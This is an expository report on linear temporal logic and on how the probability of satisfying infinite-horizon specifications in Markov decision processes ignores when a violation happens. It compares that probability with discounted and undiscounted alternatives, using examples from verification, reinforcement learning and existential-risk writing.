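# When a violation happens: time preference in the satisfaction probability of infinite-horizon temporal-logic properties

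## Temporal-logic specifications and the probability of satisfying them

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for specifying how a system should behave over time. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for verifying computer programs, and researchers have since applied it to systems that behave partly at random, such as wireless protocols, robots and learning software. Designers can seldom guarantee that such a system will meet its specification, so the usual measure is the probability that it will. Many specifications, such as "the reactor never overheats", apply to runs that never end, and a single probability then covers the entire future. Two reactors get the same probability if they are equally likely to ever overheat, even if one tends to overheat next year and the other in a century. Some researchers use this probability unchanged, some build a discount for delay into the logic,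 and some consider only a fixed period of time.

### Traces and formulas

A trace is the infinite sequence of states, or of the facts true in them, that one run of a system produces. If a program halts, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes its trace infinite by repeating the final state forever.

An LTL formula starts from plain facts about a state, such as "the door is locked", and joins them with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→). Four operators then add time:

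- **G p** ("always") holds if p is true at every step. In Cart-Pole, a standard control exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, the task is G up.
- **F p** ("eventually") holds if p is true at some step. In Mountain-Car, where a weak car has to climb out of a valley, the task is F goal.
- **X p** ("next") holds if p is true at the next step. A server that acknowledges every request one step later satisfies G(request → X acknowledged).
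- **p U q** ("until") holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. A kettle that stays on until the water boils satisfies on U boiled. If the water never boils, the formula is false, even though the kettle stays on forever.

The two control tasks come from *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021). The server comes from the slides for *Probabilistic model checking* (2010), an ESSLLI summer-school course.

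Operators can be nested, and their order matters. GF p means that at every step p is true then or later, so p is true infinitely often. FG p means that from some step onwards p is always true. In the ESSLLI slides' example, GF ready describes a server that always returns to a ready state, however often it goes down, while FG error describes one that eventually breaks permanently. The rest of this report uses G p, F p, GF p and FG p as its main examples.

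A formula is simply true or false of a whole trace. (Discounted LTL, a later variant, replaces this with values between 0 and 1 that depend on how soon things happen.)

### Chance, choice and the score

A Markov chain is the simplest model of a system that moves at random. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state. Where the system was earlier makes no difference. In the running example of the ESSLLI slides, a system tries to send a message. At each step of trying it succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01 and keeps trying with probability 0.01. The probability of ¬fail U success, meaning a success with no failure before it, is then

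0.98 + 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.01² × 0.98 + … = 98/99.

Each term is the probability of one finite beginning of a trace, found by multiplying the probabilities of its moves. The probabilities of these beginnings determine a unique probability measure on infinite traces, and Moshe Vardi showed in 1985 that every set of traces definable by an LTL formula has a probability under this measure.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent picks an action in each state, and each action leads to next states with fixed probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the history so far. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so the MDP behaves like a Markov chain.

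Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, use a small MDP in which an agent has a task and two procedures for it. The safe procedure finishes the task with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the agent to the start. The risky one finishes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a failure, after which the agent can stop or reset. Suppose the agent stops for good once it has succeeded, and compare three policies:

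- Always choosing the safe procedure gives F success a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7² × 0.3 + … = 1. It gives G ¬fail a probability of 1 too.
- Always choosing the risky procedure, with a reset after every failure, also gives F success a probability of 1, but G ¬fail only 0.5.
- Trying the safe procedure twice, then the risky one once, and then stopping whatever happens gives 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.755 on both formulas.

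The last of these policies needs memory because its action in a given state depends on how many attempts came before. Yang and colleagues point out that the best policy for an LTL formula depends in general on the history, whereas the best policy for a discounted sum of rewards can depend on the current state alone.

They also give the definition on which everything later rests. For a formula φ, let u be the function that is 1 on every trace w that satisfies φ and 0 on every other trace. The satisfaction probability of φ under a policy π is the expected value of u over the traces that π produces:

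S(π) = E[u(w)] = Pr(w satisfies φ).

The two expressions agree because the expected value of a quantity that can only be 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1. The function u depends on when events happen only if φ includes a timing requirement, for instance through the operator X.

### The score as an expected utility

Writing the score as an expected value connects it to decision theory. A lottery, in that field, is an option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked in 1944 when a person's preferences among lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of some number attached to the outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their theorem, this happens exactly when the preferences satisfy four axioms:

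- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

The number is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. It is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

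A policy in an MDP is a lottery whose prizes are traces. Anyone who ranks policies by satisfaction probability therefore ranks lotteries by the expected value of u, which makes u their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The outcomes it values are whole infinite histories, not moments or years within them. There is one technical wrinkle. The textbook theorem covers a finite set of outcomes, and an MDP can produce infinitely many traces. I don't think much hangs on this, 

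since u takes only two values: one can lump all traces into two outcomes, "satisfied" and "violated", and the finite theorem applies.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, an outcome has utility 3/4 if the person would as soon have it as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst. Under u, every trace is either a best outcome or a worst one. Two traces that both violate φ get the same number, even if we change the zero point and the unit.

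*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which compares 17 ways to state an agent's objective, points out one consequence. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces exactly one trace, and LTL can value that trace only at 0 or 1. At least two of any three such policies must therefore tie, whereas an ordinary reward function can rank all three in strict order.

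The utility reading applies to people who rank policies by satisfaction probability. An engineer might instead require a probability of at least 0.99 and be indifferent among all the policies that reach it. Subramani and colleagues show that expected utility can fail to represent such a threshold preference. No function on traces has an expected value that reproduces it, since maximising an expected value always favours raising the probability further.

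### Safety, liveness and tail properties

Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of traces. The two most important kinds are safety and liveness properties. Informally, a safety property rules out some bad thing, and a liveness property requires some good thing. The formal definitions depend on what a finite prefix of a trace can determine about whether the whole trace satisfies the property.

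P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a trace satisfying P. A violation of a safety property is therefore irreversible and happens at an identifiable time.

P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P. Satisfying P may require an endless series of events rather than a single one, as when a process must make progress infinitely often. A violation of a liveness property does not occur at any particular time, and no finite observation can reveal it.

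A small change in a formula can turn a safety property into a liveness property. "Every request gets an acknowledgement at the next step" is a safety property because one missed acknowledgement violates it, whatever happens later. Replacing "at the next step" with "eventually" makes it a liveness property, because the acknowledgement could still arrive after any finite number of steps.

Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. The kettle formula, on U boiled, combines a safety property (the kettle never goes off before the water boils) with a liveness property (the water eventually boils). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the smallest one that contains P, and the liveness property contains every trace except those that are in the safety property but not in P. Only the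 property that every trace satisfies is both a safety and a liveness property.

Tail properties come from a different question, namely whether the beginning of a trace matters at all. A tail property is one whose truth does not change when any finite beginning of the trace is changed. *Strategy Complexity* is the short way to recall the fuller title, 

Under the test in *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (2021), a run satisfies the property exactly when it still does after losing any finite beginning.

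Gaba (2026) notes in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* that GF p and FG p pass this test. G p and F p in general fail it. Adding a beginning in which p fails makes G p false, and cutting off the part of a trace that contains the only p makes F p false. Cutting off the beginning cannot make G p false, nor can adding one make F p false.

For a fact p that can be true or false at any step, the standing examples sort as follows.

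| Formula | Meaning | Safety | Liveness | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | p at every step | yes | no | no |
| F p | p at some step | no | yes | no |
| GF p | p infinitely often | no | yes | yes |
| FG p | p always, from some step on | no | yes | yes |

Any tail property that at least one trace satisfies is also a liveness property, because adding any finite prefix to that trace gives another trace that satisfies the property. The converse is false, since F p is a liveness property but not a tail property.

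### Discounting and time preference

A discount factor λ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an event's weight for each step of delay, so an event n steps away has weight λⁿ. If one step is a year, an event a century away keeps about 37% of its weight when λ is 0.99 and about 0.6% when λ is 0.95. Pure time preference means giving an event less weight only because it comes later, not because it is less certain or would do less harm.

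### Where people use the score

Probabilistic model checking software takes a model of a system and a formula and computes the probability that the system satisfies the formula. One example, from Forejt and colleagues, is the probability that an airbag fails to deploy on demand. If the model leaves choices open, the software computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies, which gives the worst and best cases. Engineers often state the requirement as a bound, such as a probability below 0.01 for FG error. They also use PCTL, a related logic that can limit the number of steps.

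In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an unknown environment. Its goal is usually to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step n weighted by λⁿ. Writing a reward function that produces the intended behaviour is hard, and Yang and colleagues describe LTL as an easier alternative. The designer writes a formula, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying it.

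*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious use in AI safety. Developers of powerful AI systems would supply a quantitative guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The world model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. The proposal does not depend on LTL, and it uses "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do, to mean the most important requirements on an AI system's behaviour, so its "safety specification" could well be a liveness property.

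The guarantee may be a proof that the system always complies or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If the specification covers an unending run, a 1% bound on violation means a satisfaction probability of at least 99%. The bound does not show whether a violation would occur in the first year or the thousandth.

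## What a satisfaction probability implies about the date of a violation

Take the safety property G p, read as "always safe", and let N be the violation time, the first year in which p fails. If N is finite, G p is false of the trace and its utility u is 0. If p never fails, N is infinite and u is 1. So u depends on the violation time in a very simple way:

u(n) = 0 for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and u(∞) = 1.

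Anyone who ranks policies by satisfaction probability is indifferent between a violation in year 1 and a violation in year one million, because the safe years before a violation add no utility.

The same thing shows up when we write the score in terms of dates:

S = 1 − [Pr(N = 1) + Pr(N = 2) + Pr(N = 3) + …].

Every year's probability has the same coefficient. Moving some probability of violation from one year to another therefore leaves S unchanged.

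When policies are ranked by satisfaction probability, no delay can make up for even a tiny increase in the probability that a violation ever happens. For example, policy A has a 0.10 probability of a violation in year 1, policy B has a 0.11 probability of one in year 100, and neither can violate at any other time. A's satisfaction probability is 0.90 and B's is 0.89, so A ranks higher. If B's possible violation is postponed to year one million and its probability is cut to 0.1001, A still ranks higher, by 0.9000 to 0.8999.

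What happens in the years after a violation also has no effect on the score. Once p has failed, G p is false whatever the system does next, so a controller that maximises the score gains nothing by repairing the damage or preventing a second failure. A designer who wants either of these has to write a different formula.

de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2003), in *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties*, point out the same feature in "eventually" formulas, which hold regardless of when the desired state arrives. They wanted a measure of how well a system meets its specification, and so proposed a logic in which "always" gets a higher value the longer the system works, even if it is certain to break in the end.

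### Counting safe years without a discount

An evaluator who does not discount the future can still prefer a later violation, so a satisfaction probability's indifference to dates does not follow from refusing to discount. Suppose an evaluator has no pure time preference and counts each safe year as worth 1, and a violation ends the run of safe years for good. A violation in year n leaves n − 1 safe years before it, so the total is 0 for a violation in year 1 and 99 for a violation in year 100. She prefers the later violation because that history contains 99 more safe years.

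Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reasons about human extinction in this undiscounted way, and the date still makes an enormous difference. He assumes that the value of a life of given quality and length does not depend on when it occurs, and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are possible. Extinction next year would prevent practically all of them, while extinction halfway through that period would prevent half.

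An undiscounted sum can also reproduce the satisfaction probability if it assigns −1 to the year of the first violation and 0 to every other year. The total is then −1 if a violation happens, whatever its date, and 0 if none does. This equals u − 1, so ranking policies by the expected total gives the same order as ranking them by S. An evaluator who counts good years doesn't discount either, but using the satisfaction probability as the score means counting only whether a violation ever happens.

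Averaging the rewards from safe years over the whole run also gives the score u. Dohmen and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, define the average payoff of an infinite run as the limit, as n grows, of the average reward over the first n steps (strictly the lower limit, since the averages may not converge). Suppose again that each safe year brings a reward of 1 and every year from the violation onwards brings 0. If the violation comes after 99 safe years, the average is 1/2 over the first 198 years, 1/100 over the first 9,900, and 0 in the limit. Any finite number of safe years is a vanishing fraction of an infinite run, so the average payoff, like u, is 0 for every finite violation time and 1 if there is no violation.

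| First violation | u | Total of safe years | Total with a penalty of 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Year 100 | 0 | 99 | −1 | 0 |
| Never | 1 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row also shows a drawback of counting years. Any policy with some chance of never violating has an infinite expected total, so the total can order violation dates but cannot rank A against B. Counting years over an infinite run requires a discount, a horizon or some other way of comparing infinite totals.

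### Cases that the indifference fits

Ignoring the date of a violation is right for a one-off harm that is equally bad whenever it happens and cuts nothing else short. For example, a chemical plant might be able to have only one accident, which would kill one person, after which the owner would replace the plant the next day with an equally good one. Production continues either way, so only the death is at stake, and an evaluator who gives a death the same weight in any year should minimise its probability.

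Another case is an absolute prohibition, such as the rule that a judge must never knowingly punish an innocent person. A judge who does so after thirty years on the bench has broken the rule as fully as one who does so in the first week. Whether the clean record makes the act less bad is an ethical question for later. Even here u may be too coarse, since many people who accept the rule would count a second innocent victim as a further wrong.

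The fit is much worse when the safe years are valuable and the violation ends them. A reactor that runs for a century before it melts down has supplied a century of electricity, but it gets the same score for "the reactor never overheats" as one that melts down on its first day.

Bostrom recommends a rule of the same form as the score for existential risk, although the date of extinction seems to matter as it does for the reactor. His rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Ignoring the date is a good approximation to counting years if the possible future is long and the dates under comparison are early. With a billion years at stake, delaying a catastrophe from year 1 to year 100 adds 99 years, or about one ten-millionth of the total. The approximation would be terrible for comparing year 1 with year 500 million.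 Bostrom says that maxipok is at best a rule of thumb.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) says that a rule like this is justified when possible futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other extremely good, with little in between and no action that could move them out of those clusters. The essay argues that this condition probably fails. In its example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% less valuable at all times. If the original future has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government, because it depends only on the probability of avoiding extinction, which rises from 0.99 to 1.

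Forethought's example is about the quality of a surviving future, but the condition also applies to violation dates. Histories with one, one thousand and 500 million good years out of a possible billion do not form two clusters. A 0-or-1 utility discards most of the difference between the first half of that range and the second.

### Persistent hazard and the tie at zero

So far each policy has had only one dangerous year, but most real systems carry some risk every year. Policy C has a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, and policy D has a constant hazard of 5% a year. The first violation comes after 1,000 years on average under C and 20 years under D.

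| Policy | Risk of a first violation | Satisfaction probability of G p |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 in year 1, then none | 0.90 |
| B | 0.11 in year 100, otherwise none | 0.89 |
| C | 0.1% in every year not yet violated | 0 |
| D | 5% in every year not yet violated | 0 |

The tie between C and D follows from multiplying the yearly chances of staying safe. Let h(t) be the hazard in year t, and suppose it is below 1 in every year. The probability of getting through the first n years without a violation is

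(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)),

and the satisfaction probability is the limit of this product as n grows. For C the product is 0.999ⁿ and for D it is 0.95ⁿ. Both tend to 0.

More generally, the limit is positive if and only if the hazards have a finite sum. Both directions are short to prove:

- Suppose the sum is infinite. Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the product over the first n years is at most e raised to the power −(h(1) + … + h(n)). The exponent goes to minus infinity, so the product goes to 0.
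- Suppose the sum is finite. Then there is a year T after which the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. Given a safe start up to T, the probability of any later violation is at most that remaining sum, so the system stays safe forever after T with probability above 1/2. The first T factors are all positive, so the full product is positive too.

The probability of never having a violation is above 0 only if the yearly hazards fall fast enough. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of n safe years is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability tends to 1/2.

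In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) works through several such sequences to explore what it would take for anything, from a species to the data on a hard drive, to last forever. In one, the probability of surviving the first year is p, and the probabilities for later years are p^b, p^(b²), p^(b³) and so on, for some b below 1. The probability of surviving forever is then p^(1/(1−b)). With b = 0.6, this equals the probability of surviving 2.5 years at the first year's risk. So a system that starts with D's hazard of 5% has a satisfaction probability of 0.95^2.5, or about 0.88, if its risk shrinks at that rate.

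Eubanks also considers someone who adds one backup drive a year and replaces any that fail. Each drive fails in a given year with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the data are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. This happens in year n with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the data last forever with probability 0.289. But if there is also a constant chance, however small, of a disaster that destroys every copy at once, such as a giant comet, that probability is 0 again.

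The same condition arises in the statistics of lifespans. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) notes that if the cumulative hazard, the continuous-time counterpart of the sum, stays finite over unlimited time, then some fraction of cases, sometimes called the cure fraction, never fails.

Under this condition, step-by-step improvements to a system can leave its score unchanged. If engineers make policy C perfectly safe for its first million years, after which the 0.1% hazard returns, the score stays at 0. It also stays at 0 if they replace D with C, which cuts the hazard fifty-fold in every year.

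*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a civilisation whose yearly risk of catastrophe depends on its technology. The probability of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative hazard. A temporary speed-up in technological progress shortens the time spent at risky stages, which raises the probability of survival if X is finite, but if X is infinite, that probability is 0 with or without the speed-up. Permanent stagnation at any risky level of technology makes X infinite, even if the yearly risk is low.

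Their model leaves out natural catastrophes, for which they cite an estimated hazard below one in 870,000 a year. If we added a constant natural hazard of even one in a billion a year, every policy would score 0, and the score could no longer rank them.

### How easily the score reaches zero

Ehlers, Moarref and Topcu (2016), in *Risk-Averse ω-regular Markov Decision Process Control*, simulate a robot that moves at constant speed around a walled area of 70 by 40 cells. At each step it can try to turn, but with probability 0.2 the turn fails and the robot keeps its heading. From any position, at most 35 failed turns in a row will take it into a wall, so its chance of crashing within the next 35 steps is always at least 0.2³⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁵. The robot therefore crashes eventually with probability 1 under every policy, and a controller that steers away from the walls has the same satisfaction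 probability of 0 as one that heads straight for them. Ehlers and colleagues conclude that under the usual objective "all controllers are equally bad", and propose a second criterion for choosing among them.

The probability of staying safe forever can be 0 even if some states carry no hazard, because it depends on whether the system can reach somewhere permanently safe. *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) makes this precise with absorbing sets, which are sets of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and the safe region is closed and bounded, the probability of staying safe forever is 0 from every starting state if and only if the safe region contains no absorbing set. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*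 (2014) extends this to systems with choices, where a policy can keep the system in a region forever with positive probability only if the region contains a set where the policy can hold the system for good.

Tkachev and Abate also show how fragile a positive score is. Suppose a system does have an absorbing set inside its safe region, so that it scores 1 from some states. Now let it jump, with probability δ at every step, to a random state that may lie outside the region. This changes each one-step probability by an amount proportional to δ, but the score drops to 0 everywhere for any δ > 0.

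Researchers nevertheless continue to look for guarantees over unlimited time. One obstacle is finding the absorbing sets. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, listed computing them for systems with continuous states as an open problem. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, avoid part of this problem by searching for a robust invariant set, which the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance. They then use samples of the disturbance to bound the probability that the system safely reaches this set within a finite time, after which it stays safe forever.

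The method assumes that disturbances come from a bounded set, and dropping this assumption can change the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. For example, gusts of wind may push a drone off course. If the model caps the strength of a gust, there may be a region from which no gust can force the drone out of its permitted airspace, and from there the satisfaction probability is 1. If the model uses a bell curve instead, arbitrarily strong gusts have a tiny but positive probability at every step, and the satisfaction probability is 0, even though the two models could agree closely on every recorded gust.

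### Tail properties and finite periods

A single year of failure violates G p, but no finite period of safety is enough to satisfy it. GF p and FG p are tail properties, so a finite period of safety or failure doesn't affect whether they hold.

Yang and colleagues write the task of swinging up a pendulum as FG up, which is satisfied if the pendulum eventually stays up forever. A pendulum that hangs down for a century first still has a utility of 1, while one that stays up for a million years and then falls for good has a utility of 0.

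The score therefore does not penalize finite delays. Suppose a controller can swing the pendulum up at any time, and waiting does no damage. Waiting another year never lowers the score it can still achieve, so the score never favors starting now over starting a year later. But if the controller waits every year, it never swings the pendulum up, and the score is 0. The same is true of F p.

GF p is even more permissive, since p can become ever rarer. If p holds only in years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, GF p is true because p holds infinitely often, but the share of years in which p holds tends to 0. The average payoff from earlier, with 1 for each year in which p holds, would be 0 here, so the score does not match a long-run average for this property.

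Ehlers and colleagues see the lack of deadlines as an advantage. In their example, a patrol must visit two regions infinitely often, with no maximum time between visits. The designer doesn't have to choose a timetable, and the robot can take a slow route if that is safer. With deadlines, the designer would have to trade the length of each patrol against the risk of a crash. These are good reasons to leave the exact timing open, but they give less support for treating a gap of a century as no worse than a gap of an hour.

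Persistent risk also affects tail properties differently from G p, because a single failure need not violate them. Suppose a system fails each year with some probability, independently of other years, and engineers always repair it before the next year. Let p mean that the system works throughout the year.

| Probability of failure in year t | G p | FG p | GF p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
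| 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With a constant probability of failure, failures recur forever, so FG p is false with probability 1. In the last row the expected number of failures is finite, so with probability 1 they eventually stop and FG p is true. GF p could be false only if the system failed every year from some year on, which has probability 0 even when the chance of failure is 99% a year.

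A system that is down for 99 years in every 100 on average therefore satisfies GF p with probability 1, as does one that is down for one year in a thousand. In such a model, where the years are independent of one another, every tail property has probability 0 or 1 by Kolmogorov's zero-one law.

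## The case for leaving the probability undiscounted

The satisfaction probability comes from research on verifying programs that make random choices. Vardi showed in 1985 that this probability always exists. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) determined how much computation it takes to test whether such a program satisfies an LTL formula. Random choices can make a program faster, but Courcoubetis and Yannakakis note that their effects are sometimes hard to grasp by intuition. A verifier wants to know whether the program is correct, and a program that can deadlock has the same bug whether the deadlock occurs today or in ten years.

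Researchers still separate correctness from performance in this way. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) contrasts rewards with requirements such as a self-driving car reaching its destination without hitting an obstacle. The paper studies ω-regular objectives, the class of properties that a finite automaton can check on infinite traces, which includes every LTL property.

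### A guarantee with no expiry date

If G p has a satisfaction probability of 0.99, then on average one run in a hundred violates p at some point. *RECREG* (2026), a method for keeping learning agents safe, uses this kind of probability as a constraint. The agent maximises its reward subject to a minimum probability of never violating a safety property. Whoever sets that minimum doesn't have to predict how long the system will stay in service, or decide how much next year matters compared with this one.

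A discounted score is harder to interpret than a satisfaction probability. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of discounted LTL in which G p has the value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at position n of the trace, and 1 if it never fails. If the present is position 0, n is the violation time N. With λ = 0.99, a system that is certain to fail in year 229 scores 0.90, and so does a system with a 10% chance of failing in year 1 and no risk afterwards. The first system would score 0.99999 with λ = 0.95 and only 0.20 with λ = 0.999, while the second would stay near 0.90. The ranking therefore depends on λ, which the specification does not determine. The satisfaction probabilities of the two systems are 0 and 0.90, regardless of λ.

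Leaving λ out is the same as setting it to 1, which is itself a view about how much the date of a violation matters. Whether that view is fair is an ethical question for later. A guarantee about all future time also holds only if the model stays accurate for all future time.

### Putting the deadline in the formula

The usual answer to people who care about timing is to write it into the specification. If a server must acknowledge every request within three steps, the designer can write G(request → X(ack or X(ack or X ack))), and the satisfaction probability then accounts for the deadline. Anyone who reads the formula can see the deadline and dispute it. Different parts of a specification can have different deadlines, or none.

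This works better for hard deadlines than for a general wish that violations come late. A deadline of 100 years treats years 1 and 99 alike, and years 99 and 101 as opposites. To express the general wish through deadlines, one needs the probability of "no violation in the first T years" for every T, plus some way to weight these probabilities. Discounting is one way. Since 1 − λᴺ = (1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λᴺ⁻¹), the expected discounted value of G p is

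E[1 − λᴺ] = (1 − λ) × [Pr(N > 0) + λ Pr(N > 1) + λ² Pr(N > 2) + …],

which is a weighted average of the deadline probabilities. A defender of the undiscounted score can publish the separate probabilities and leave the weights to the reader. But an agent that has to pick one policy needs a single ranking, and then somebody has to choose the weights.

Designers can also keep timing out of the formula and put it in a second objective. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) requires the policy to satisfy the LTL formula with probability 1, and uses a discounted reward to choose among the policies that do. A robot's policy can then favor early rewards over late ones, but not by lowering the probability that the robot completes its mission.

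### Steps of different lengths

The modeller chooses how much time one step of a trace covers. Leslie Lamport, in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983), introduced the idea that a specification should be invariant under stuttering, meaning that repeating states of the trace in place, each a finite number of times, does not change whether the specification is true. Lamport's *Stuttering Steps* (2018) gives the reason that no single global clock controls all systems, and if each specification counted the ticks of its own clock, it would be hard to show that one system implements another.

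Every LTL formula without the operator X is stutter-invariant, because G, F and U depend only on which states occur and in what order, and repeating a state changes neither. *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* (1997) proves the converse, that every stutter-invariant LTL property can be written without X.

Suppose a system fails two years from now, and one modeller records its state every year while another does so every half-year.

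| Recording | Trace | G p | Discounted G p, λ = 0.95 | No violation within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | p, p, ¬p, ¬p, … | false | 0.10 | false |
| Half-yearly | p, p, p, p, ¬p, ¬p, … | false | 0.19 | true |

Only G p has the same value for both modellers. In this case, the second modeller can remove the other differences by using the square root of 0.95 as the discount factor and doubling the horizon. But no constant factor works if the steps differ in length, as in a model that records a state whenever a message arrives. One then has to discount by clock time, which requires a clock in the model. The argument is therefore strong against discounting by step count but weak against discounting by clock time.

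It also fits poorly with the advice to write deadlines into formulas, because the server's deadline uses X to count steps. A clock helps here too. If every state includes the date, "no violation in the first 100 years" becomes p U (year > 100), which contains no X and keeps its truth value however finely the modeller divides the years. Including the date can make the model larger, since each state may need a separate copy for every date up to the deadline.

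### Computing the best policy

For any LTL formula and any finite MDP with known probabilities, some policy attains the highest possible satisfaction probability. It needs only finite memory, and a computer can find it. The standard method has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads the trace and whose current state records the progress so far.
2. Combine the two models into a product MDP, in which each state is a pair of an MDP state and an automaton state.
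3. Find all the states of the product from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.
4. Find the policy with the highest probability of reaching one of those states.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) credit Courcoubetis and Yannakakis with the last two steps. They point out that the set of probability-1 states depends only on which transitions are possible, so errors in the estimated probabilities affect it only if they make a possible transition look impossible or an impossible one look possible. This leaves a plain "eventually" problem. In *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, Baier, Hermanns and Katoen survey the large field that has grown from this work since the early 1990s.

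An example in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows how the automaton supplies the policy's memory. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once. From the road it can either stay on the road or drive to the station, and from the station it returns to the road. The automaton's three states record whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one. Under the best policy, the car drives to the station once and then stays on the road, which satisfies the requirement with probability 1. Under a policy based only on the car's location, the car would either never visit the station or keep going back.

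Alur and colleagues show that in discounted LTL, the best policy can need infinite memory if the operators have different discount factors, and they list computing optimal policies in this case as an open problem. If all the operators share one discount factor, finite memory is enough and the best policy can be computed. The undiscounted score's guarantee of a computable, finite-memory optimal policy is therefore an advantage only over the version of discounted LTL that allows different discount factors.

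The method's running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and no algorithm avoids this in the worst case. If the system leaves no choices open, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis give an algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. The guarantee also depends on the agent seeing the state. Latha and colleagues consider agents that see it only partly, in models that give a range for each transition probability. For such agents, no algorithm can decide in general whether the agent can guarantee a given satisfaction probability, even for a safety property.

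### Breaking the tie between C and D

The complaint remains that policies C and D both score 0, even though their yearly hazards are 0.1% and 5%. A defender of the score can respond by ranking tied policies by their discounted scores as λ approaches 1.

Under a constant hazard h, the probability of n safe years is (1 − h)ⁿ. Putting this into the weighted average above gives a geometric series:

E[1 − λᴺ] = (1 − λ) × [1 + λ(1 − h) + λ²(1 − h)² + …] = (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + λh).

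| λ | Score of C | Score of D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.168 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.0196 | 25.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0909 | 0.0020 | 45.5 |

As λ goes to 1, both scores tend to the satisfaction probability, 0, but C scores higher than D at every λ below 1, and the ratio of C's score to D's tends to 50. Dividing the score by 1 − λ and letting λ go to 1 gives 1/h, the expected time to violation, which is 1,000 years for C and 20 for D. The tie-break therefore favours the policy with more expected safe years, without anyone having to pick a λ.

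David Blackwell studied this kind of comparison in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted reward for every λ between some threshold and 1. Such a policy exists in every finite MDP and also has the highest long-run average reward. For G p, with a reward of 1 for each safe year, the average over an infinite run equals u, so a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the satisfaction probability. The two criteria therefore reduce to one for safety properties, which is to prefer the policy that scores higher for all λ close enough to 1.

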